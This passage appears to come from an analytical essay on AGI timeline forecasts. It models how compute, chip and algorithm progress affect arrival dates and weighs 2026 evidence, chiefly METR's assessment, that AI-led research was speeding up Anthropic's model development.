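The largest gap in the table, more than 20 years, must come from different beliefs about how AI will progress. Neither the panel nor the AI Futures Project requires physical work, so that can't explain the gap. Their definitions do differ, but that difference should have put the dates in the opposite order. The AI Futures Project's strongest milestone is in most respects harder than the panel's, since it demands better performance than top experts at virtually everything, though it has no limit on cost. The AI Futures Project still gives it a substantial chance before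 2028, while the panel's median is 2050.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation can show which beliefs matter most. Suppose effective compute grows 14-fold each year from January 2027, the rate implied by the trends in Suleyman's essay, until January 2029, when spending stops growing for the reasons Nesov gave. After that, better chips multiply effective compute by 1.4 each year and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8, for a combined factor of about 4.

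Effective compute is then 14 × 14 = 196 times its starting level after two years. If human-level AI needs R times the effective compute of January 2027, and R is more than 196, the remaining wait is

years after January 2029 = ln(R/196)/ln 4

In the last two columns, either chips or algorithms stop improving in January 2029.

| Requirement, relative to January 2027 | Both keep improving | Chips stop | Algorithms stop |
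|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | autumn 2028 | autumn 2028 | autumn 2028 |
| 10,000 times | late 2031 | autumn 2032 | 2040 |
| 1 million times | early 2035 | spring 2037 | 2054 |
| 100 million times | mid-2038 | late 2041 | 2068 |

These requirements are invented, but they fall within the range forecasters have considered. Cotra's model implies a requirement of roughly a few million times the 2027 level for a brain-sized network that has to work for a year before anyone can judge the result.

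If the requirement is a million times today's level, ending improvement in chips would delay the date by a little over two years, while ending improvement in algorithms would delay it by about 19. If algorithms improve by a factor of 2.1 each year, the estimate from Gundlach and colleagues, the date moves from early 2035 to mid-2037, about the same delay as if chips stopped improving. If algorithms improve by a factor of 6 each year, the date moves up to spring 2032.

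The amount of compute AGI requires is at least as important. Once compute growth has slowed to 4 times a year, every extra factor of 100 in the requirement adds more than three years, and estimates of the requirement differ by many factors of 100. A year's delay to the whole chip roadmap would add only about three months. The interval between Nvidia's releases therefore has little effect on the forecast date, even though much of the argument about Suleyman's forecast is about that interval.

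Spending matters too. If growth of 14 times a year could continue, the million-fold requirement would take only until the spring of 2032.

The calculation probably understates how much chips matter, because it leaves out the memory and speed of a rack and the compute that researchers need for experiments.

### Which input each forecaster disputes

In 2024, Altman and Suleyman differed mainly on how much compute AGI would require, though neither gave a number. Byrnes thinks the right algorithm would need very little. As of 2025, Sutskever and Karpathy thought present methods would not reach AGI even with far more compute, so on their view the requirement in this calculation is unlimited until somebody finds a better method.

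Nesov disagrees with Suleyman's 2026 view of how fast the quantity of hardware can grow. Their dates would differ most for requirements that companies can't reach before 2029. Dettmers disputes the factor of 1.4 for chips. If physical work is left out, this is his main disagreement with the other forecasters, and in the table above it changes the date by only a few years when the requirement is a millionfold increase or less.

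The panel's median is harder to explain. If effective compute kept growing by a factor of 4 each year, by 2050 it would reach about 10^15 times its 2027 level, more than even Cotra's evolution anchor requires. An expert who expects AGI in 2050 therefore probably thinks that algorithmic progress will slow greatly, or that compute isn't the main obstacle. Both views are reasonable, since nobody knows whether algorithms can keep improving by a factor of 2.8 each year for two decades, but we can't tell from the survey answers which one the experts hold.

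Lifland and his co-authors expect algorithms to improve much faster than 2.8 times a year because AI will do more and more of the research. If they are right, the constant rates in the calculation are wrong from the start.

### Automated research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures came from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Two months later METR published its assessment of how much this was speeding up the company.

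METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before rests largely on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

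Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, roughly the result of attributing 80% of the increase to AI. They thought this was five months ahead of AI 2027, their group's 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In August they had thought the world was moving at only 70–90% of that scenario's speed.

A speed-up of 1.7 sounds modest, but it would change the illustrative calculation greatly. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of index points. Progress 1.7 times as fast as growth of 14 times a year then means growth of

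14^1.7 ≈ 89 times a year

If physical compute still grows only 5 times a year, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of about 18, instead of 2.8. At that rate, the million-fold requirement is met in mid-2030 instead of early 2035. This assumes that the speed-up stays constant, even through the slowdown in spending. With a speed-up of 1.3, the low end of METR's range for the total acceleration, the date is early 2032.

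AI Futures expects the speed-up to grow. It extended recent trends in different ways, without modelling any further effect of automation, and got dates for the superhuman researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028. It also ran its full model many times and kept only the runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. Those runs had a median date of February 2027, and the ones that also matched an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May gave a later date.

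Most of these results depend on METR's report, Anthropic's own figures, or both, so they are less independent than they look. Before the report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Keeping only the runs that match such a surprise makes sense if the model is sound and the world is on one of its fast paths, but the surprise is also evidence that the model is wrong. The forecasters looked for an explanation and reached no firm conclusion. They had been reassured in August when three methods agreed, but a large revision still followed in November.

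There are several reasons to doubt the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thought growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later increase. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest. In October, Anthropic employees reported working up to 12 times as fast with the newest internal model, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

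According to Naam, the length of the research tasks that agents at OpenAI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either AI 2027 or the METR trend implied. This directly challenges forecasts based on time horizons. It is a weaker objection to METR's finding, because agents can speed up researchers without finishing long tasks alone, and METR reported that Anthropic's staff used AI mostly as an assistant.

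Anthropic's own account partly supports the acceleration. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, although the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Before these documents appeared, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Zvi.

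Google's leaders have made similar claims without publishing comparable measurements. The personal blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, quotes Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). The blogger also says that OpenAI gave its newest Astra model a "High" rating for AI self-improvement in November. The blog is a weak source for that rating, and neither the quote nor the rating shows how much faster research had become.

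Reactions to METR's report varied even among people who worry about rapid progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless companies slow down. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate needed far more and better evidence.

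METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about these obstacles several times and had no confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic removed the analysis of these obstacles from the published report. The omission matters for hardware because a shortage of compute for experiments would make chips the limit on automated research too.
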